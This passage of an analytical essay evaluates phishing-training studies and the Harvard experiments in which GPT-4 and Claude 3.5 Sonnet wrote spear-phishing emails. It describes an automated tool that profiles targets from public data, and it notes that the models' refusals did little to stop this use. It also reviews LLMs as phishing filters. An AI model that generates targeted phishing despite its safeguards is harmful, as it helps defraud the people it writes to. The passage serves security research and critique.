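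Larger studies have since supported a milder version of the claim. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) ran an eight-month experiment with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a California hospital system. They randomly assigned employees to a control group or to different forms of embedded training, and sent ten simulated phishing emails. The trained employees' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. How recently someone had completed the annual awareness course made no significant difference.

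Most people who reached a training page spent a minute or less on it, so the study partly tested lessons that employees did not read. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19 percent less likely to fail later, but they had chosen to finish it and may have been more careful to begin with. The subject of the email mattered far more than the training. Fewer than 2 percent clicked on a request to update an Outlook password, while about 31 percent clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy.

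Rozema and Davis studied 12,511 employees and found that training had no significant effect on clicking or reporting. Lain and co-authors found that embedded training did not make employees more resilient, and may have made some more susceptible. These large studies of real workplaces, in three industries or countries, deserve more weight than small experiments on students. However, they tested training as companies commonly deliver it, so a better course might do more.

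Some studies do favour training. In *School of Phish*, Kumaraguru, Cranshaw and colleagues (2009) tested embedded training on 515 people at Carnegie Mellon University. Trained participants were still less likely to fall for phishing 28 days later, and the training did not make them avoid legitimate links. In *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time*, Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues (2020) followed employees of a German public authority after a course. The employees were still better at telling phishing from genuine email after four months, but not after six. A short video or interactive reminder restored the improvement for at least another six months. That study measured whether employees could recognise phishing, which is an easier test than whether they click on unexpected phishing emails.

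Vishwanath's claim is therefore too strong. Some training has worked, and an effect that lasts four months is useful to an employer who can remind staff twice a year. He is right that the training most companies buy seems to achieve little, and the evidence for this is now much better than it was when he wrote the book.

None of it is evidence for the CRS. Ho and colleagues compared training with no training, and did not test whether diagnosing each user first would have helped. Their results also raise a problem for Vishwanath. He would still send many users to a course, and even a course that matches someone's weakness does nothing if they close the page. A fair trial would survey all employees, randomly assign some to the remedy the survey recommends and the rest to a standard course, and compare how the two groups respond to later attacks. No independent researcher appears to have published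 such a trial. Vishwanath told Barclay Damon that his approach could reduce the stubborn 10 percent of clickers to less than 1 percent, but he offered no data.

He also has a commercial interest in the question. He criticises vendors for selling training that always leads to more training, but his own firm advises companies on a competing approach that itself needs repeating every year. In his favour, the book explains the method to anyone who buys it, and he says companies can add it to the training they already have. He also told Barclay Damon that he was working with some of the newer vendors, so he is not only their competitor.

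Cedarbaum noticed the same tension. He wrote that the book moves between "the voice of a social scientist and the voice of a salesman", and that Vishwanath sometimes gives five or seven reasons why his methods beat the competition's. Cedarbaum is a law professor and former White House lawyer, not a behavioural scientist, and his review is largely favourable. He agreed that employers should measure how difficult their test emails are and find out what users were thinking and what their habits are. But he found that the book seldom gives more than anecdotes about individual organisations, and that Vishwanath is less clear than the NIST researchers about what testing he did. He suggested that Vishwanath work with an independent organisation to build a public database of results from researchers and companies, so that others could test and improve the methods.

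## Experiments on AI-generated phishing, 2023 to 2026

After *The Weakest Link* came out, Vishwanath joined a team that tested whether language models could write phishing emails as well as people can. Fredrik Heiding of Harvard University led the research, and the security expert Bruce Schneier, also at Harvard, took part. The team ran one experiment in 2023 with OpenAI's GPT-4 and another in 2024 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models are now several generations old, so the results reflect what AI could do then.

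### The V-Triad

In the first experiment, the people competing against the AI wrote their emails using the V-Triad, the framework Vishwanath also uses to design test emails for the Cyber Risk Survey. Heiding, Schneier and colleagues list its parts as credibility, compatibility and customizability in *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models* (2024). An email is credible if it looks genuine to the recipient and compatible if it makes sense for that particular person to receive it. Customizability concerns whether the email or the site it links to behaves as the recipient expects. The parcel email that fooled Anna in the earlier example was credible because of the courier's logo and compatible because she had ordered something.

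Heiding, Lermen and colleagues define the V-Triad differently in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, their 2026 article on the second experiment. They call its parts visibility (how easily the message catches the recipient's attention), vulnerability (the mental shortcuts and circumstances that make someone likely to comply) and volatility (pressures of the moment, such as urgency). The definitions differ in substance as well as name, because vulnerability and volatility describe the recipient and the situation rather than the message.

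Both papers cite Vishwanath's book as their source. The 2024 terms are more likely to be the book's own, because that paper reproduces the book's diagram of the framework. The 2026 article also returns to credibility and relevance when it explains how the researchers wrote their emails.

### GPT-4 against human writers

The team first reported the 2023 experiment in a preprint, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023). They recruited 112 people through flyers and mailing lists at a university, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups. Every group received an offer connected with Starbucks. The control group got a phishing email that the researchers had found online. GPT-4 wrote the second group's email, and the researchers wrote the third group's using the V-Triad. For the fourth group, GPT-4 wrote the email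 and the researchers used the V-Triad to guide and improve it.

| Email | Clicked, all participants | Clicked, active participants only |
|---|---|---|
| Existing phishing email | 19% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 44% |
| V-Triad | 69% | 79% |
| GPT-4 and V-Triad | 43% | 81% |

The second column of results leaves out people who may never have opened the email, but the way it does so inflates the click-through rate. Anyone who clicked counted as active, while people who did not click counted only if they answered a survey afterwards. The two figures for the combined approach imply that almost half of that group was inactive, compared with about one in eight in the V-Triad group. The team concluded that people and GPT-4 together did at least as well as people alone. That is true only among active participants; across all participants, the combined approach was 26 points behind.

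Each group also received essentially one email, so the experiment compared four particular emails as much as four ways of writing them. The researchers' own email named the university and included a logo, while GPT-4's email did not name the university. GPT-4 did include the name when given a slightly different prompt, so some of the gap between it and the human writers reflects how the researchers worded their request.

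All the emails ended with a note saying they were part of a research study and did not come from Starbucks. Only one participant mentioned the note afterwards. Others may have seen it without saying so, but the result fits Vishwanath's earlier finding that people overlook plain signs that an email is fake. Participants also disagreed about what counted as a sign. The free gift card attracted some and made others suspicious.

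### Automating the whole attack

In 2023 the researchers still had to collect information about their targets by hand, through a sign-up questionnaire. In the preprint, Heiding and colleagues estimated that an attacker who valued an hour at $100 would need to make $13.30 from each successful attack to break even on traditional spear phishing. They expected this to fall to $0.34 if AI did both the research and the writing.

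For their second experiment, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) built a tool that searched the web for public information about a person, compiled a profile, and wrote an email to match. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* reports that the profile was accurate and useful for 88 percent of targets. For 8 percent, the tool found the right person but little information, and for 4 percent it described somebody else. The models' built-in refusals did little to hinder the researchers, who point out that a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one mainly in the sender's intentions.

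The 101 participants again came from universities and expected marketing emails. In the control group, 12 percent clicked on a generic phishing email. The click-through rate was 54 percent for an email by human experts, 54 percent for the fully automated emails, and 56 percent for AI emails that the researchers had checked and could edit. They changed the text of about half of these last emails, usually by only a word or two.

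The team concluded that AI now performed on par with human experts. The evidence for this is weaker than the percentages suggest, because the groups were small. The experts' emails drew clicks from 13 of 24 people and the automated emails from 14 of 26, so the true rates could differ by more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The researchers had planned the sample size to detect large effects. It was big enough to show that both kinds of email beat the generic one, but showing that two methods are equally good takes far more people.

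The AI also had the advantage of personalisation. The human experts, who were the researchers themselves, wrote a single invitation to join interdisciplinary research projects and sent it to everyone in their group. The AI wrote each person a separate email, which might mention their latest paper. About 40 percent of the people in the AI groups who explained their reaction said that the personalisation made them trust the email, compared with about 20 percent in the expert group. An expert with half an hour for each target might have done better than 54 percent. The AI also had human help, since the researchers had built the V-Triad and the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles of persuasion into its instructions.

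A formatting mistake further complicates the comparison. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link covered the rest of the message instead of a few words. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked (72 percent, by Heiding and colleagues' count), compared with 5 of the 13 (about 38 percent) who received correctly formatted emails. The larger link may have been easier to notice or to click by accident, but the difference is not statistically significant and may be due to chance. If the mistake did increase clicks, the AI emails did better than the expert emails would have done without it.

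Differences between the two experiments make it hard to tell how far AI caught up with people in a year. Counting all participants, the human-written email's click rate was 39 points higher than that of GPT-4's email in 2023, and by 2024 the gap had closed. AI's rate had risen by 24 points and the human experts' rate had fallen by 15, presumably not because the experts had become worse at writing. The offer had changed from a gift card to a research project, and in 2023 the team had sent the email a second time to anyone who did not click. The AI's task had also changed, from writing one email for everybody to writing one for each person.

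The team also graded the AI's emails and found that 71 percent needed no changes in 2024, up from 25 percent in 2023. The 2023 percentages are all multiples of 25, which suggests a sample of only four emails, and the researchers did the grading themselves. AI very probably improved at phishing between the two experiments, but the experiments are too different to show by how much.

### Is AI phishing profitable?

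The team used its click-through rates to estimate what an attacker could earn. The expected profit from one email is the chance of a click, multiplied by the payoff from a successful attack and by the chance that a click leads to that payoff, minus the cost of sending the email. For the fully automated emails, with a medium estimate of that last chance, this gives

0.538 × $136 × 0.0235 − $0.05 ≈ $1.67.

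In the model, each email takes the attacker one minute, so an hour's 60 emails bring in about $100. The attacker could have spent the hour in an ordinary job, so the researchers subtract the average US hourly wage of $34.55. That leaves a profit of about $66 an hour.

The conversion rate, 0.0235, is the least certain number. Nobody has a credible estimate of how often a click on a phishing link earns the attacker money, so Heiding and colleagues borrowed a figure from marketing, where 2.35 percent is the median across industries. How often people buy something after clicking on an advertisement is a doubtful guide to how often they type in a password after clicking on a phishing link. The team also tried the rates for real estate (0.6 percent) and for food and beverages (7.9 percent). At the low rate, the attacker would earn $11 an hour less than in the ordinary job, while at the high rate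 the profit would be about $310 an hour. The $136 payoff is an industry average that covers everything from useless passwords to large frauds.

In both versions of the paper, the team says AI can raise the profitability of phishing by up to 50 times. The closest figure is in the preprint's table of hourly profits, where the automated emails earn $338.60 and the expert emails $6.10, a ratio of about 55. That comparison assumes the highest conversion rate and an attacker who could otherwise earn only an average Russian wage. The 2026 article uses a global average wage instead, which lowers the ratio to about 36. No such ratio exists for an attacker in the United States, because the expert emails lose money at every conversion rate the team tried.

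Much of the advantage also depends on how the model counts the experts' time. It assigns 30 minutes to every expert email, which is about right for researching and writing to one person, but in the experiment the experts wrote one email for 24 people. If we spread the half hour over the whole group, the same formula gives the experts about $48 an hour at US wages and the medium conversion rate, not far below the AI's $66. The researchers reasonably object that such an email would not work on a larger and more varied audience. Their strongest economic argument is therefore that AI can tailor emails to thousands of people at about four cents each.

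The team estimates that building the tool would cost an attacker $16,120, based on its own working time. Assuming low wages and the medium conversion rate, the attacker would need to target 9,878 people to recover this cost. A criminal group could easily target that many, and would need to build the tool only once.

### Language models as filters

The researchers also tested whether language models could recognise phishing. In 2023 they gave four chatbots 20 emails each. Claude, which performed best, recognised the purpose of only one of GPT-4's four phishing emails when asked what each was for, but identified all four as suspicious when asked directly whether they were. Google's Bard raised its estimate of how likely an email was to be suspicious each time the researchers repeated the question, until it rated even harmless emails as certain to be suspicious.

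The second study used 381 emails and counted an email as detected if the model gave it at least a 50 percent chance of being suspicious. Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25 percent of the phishing emails and raised no false alarms. OpenAI's GPT-4o did much worse.

| Emails | Number | Flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 18 | 0% | 11% |
| AI-written, sent to participants | 51 | 100% | 15% |
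| AI-written, for invented people | 250 | 100% | 2–50%, depending on the model that wrote them |
| Ordinary phishing | 53 | 81% | 69% |
| Written by human experts | 9 | 100% | 55% |

The absence of false alarms is weak evidence because only 18 of the emails were legitimate. A filter that wrongly flagged 15 percent of genuine email would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing all 18. If an employee received 50 genuine emails a day, such a filter would stop seven or eight of them, and people would soon switch it off.

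The detection rate also depends on the mix of emails. The team's own tool or instructions had produced 301 of the 363 phishing emails, and Claude caught all of them. Its ten misses were all among the 53 ordinary phishing emails, the kind that people are most likely to receive. The researchers had expected those to be easy to detect. A test with thousands of genuine emails and recent phishing from many sources would show much better whether a company could rely on such a filter.

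Cost is less of an obstacle. Heiding and colleagues estimated that screening 1,000 emails with one of three 2025 models costs $3 to $9. Under their lowest conversion rate, screening pays for itself if phishing makes up at least 0.69 to 2.56 percent of all email, depending on the model. They put the actual share at about 1 percent, so only the cheapest model would clearly be worth using. Under their highest conversion rate, all three would be worth using.

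### Tests on thousands of employees

The best independent check on the Harvard experiments is *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), for which Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German technical university. They started with only email addresses and found public information about roughly half of the employees. Language models used this information to write personalised emails to 3,310 of them, and 10.0 percent clicked. Generic emails had a click-through rate of about 4 percent, whether a person or a model had written them. The researchers reported that personalisation almost tripled clicks and cost about three cents per email.

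The comparison is not quite fair, because most recipients of the generic emails had no public profile. Generic emails also went to 600 people who did have one, in smaller groups whose click-through rates ranged from 3.3 to 7.6 percent and averaged about 6. Among comparable people, personalisation probably less than doubled clicks, which is still a large effect at a cost of three cents.

A senior researcher's emails did better than the models'. The researcher spent seven minutes on each of 100 emails, using the same kind of public information, and 24 percent of recipients clicked. This is a cleaner comparison than the Harvard one because both the researcher and the models tailored their emails to each person. But the models were small enough to run on the research team's own computers, a choice made partly to protect employees' privacy, and they were weaker than the leading models of the time.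 Czybik and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. We can't tell from either study how the best models of late 2026 compare with a skilled person, though it would be surprising if those models did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The people with the most information online were the least likely to click on the personalized emails. When given a long profile, the models tended to paraphrase it and stray from its details, so the emails were less specific. Better models may not have this problem. People with large public profiles may also receive more unsolicited invitations and be quicker to ignore them.

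The click rate was 54 percent in the Harvard experiment and 10 percent in the Braunschweig one because the Harvard participants had signed up to receive emails, while the Braunschweig employees had just been warned about a phishing exercise and told to delete anything suspicious. Neither rate is a good forecast for an ordinary workplace. Even so, the Harvard figures seem to have been cited as rates for real attacks. The review *Systematizing Generation, Characteristics, and Defenses in LLM-Generated Phishing*, by Fengchao Chen and colleagues, cites an industry report for the claim that AI-enabled phishing operations reach click-through rates of up to 54 percent, against roughly 12 percent for traditional campaigns. These numbers match those from the Harvard experiment, which had 101 volunteers, and probably come from it.

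Other large field tests have used AI to write generic emails. According to Czybik and colleagues, Weinz and co-authors sent phishing emails to 36,699 people in organisations of different sizes, and in some cases the AI-written messages outperformed traditional ones. At another university, Bethany and co-authors found that AI-written emails posing as internal messages could work as well as human-written ones. Together, the field tests provide stronger evidence that AI can match people at generic phishing than that it had matched them at spear phishing by 2024.

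### The team's views and Vishwanath's own

In 2023 the researchers wrote that language models were not yet as successful as human experts. A year later they wrote that the models would soon surpass experts, and that AI increased attackers' incentives far more than it helped defenders. In the 2026 article they took a more balanced view, writing that AI "neither dooms nor saves cybersecurity". They still expected attackers to benefit first, because attackers can start at once, while an organisation has to choose a filter, pay for it and persuade its staff to trust it.

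It is hard to tell how far the papers' forecasts reflect Vishwanath's own views. His listed contributions to the 2026 article are supervision, methodology and helping to conceive the study, but not running the experiment or writing the text. He co-wrote the 2024 *Harvard Business Review* article on AI and phishing with Heiding and Schneier. Statements about AI by Vishwanath alone are hard to find, so the forecasts are best attributed to the team.

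His influence on the methods is easier to see. Besides the V-Triad, the team took from his book the practice of asking people to explain in their own words why they did or did not click. As in the Cyber Risk Survey, this probably works poorly for people who click out of habit. The researchers also worked together to sort the answers into categories, without checking whether people working separately would have sorted them the same way.

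The team's main proposal for defence also resembles Vishwanath's older argument that employers should find out what each user is vulnerable to. Heiding and colleagues suggest using the profiles an attacker's AI would compile to show people which attacks are likely to fool them and which personal details they might take offline. But such a profile contains only what the web reveals about a person's work and interests, so it might show that Ben orders parcels but would miss his habit of clearing his inbox on the way to meetings. The team did not test whether showing people their profiles makes them safer.
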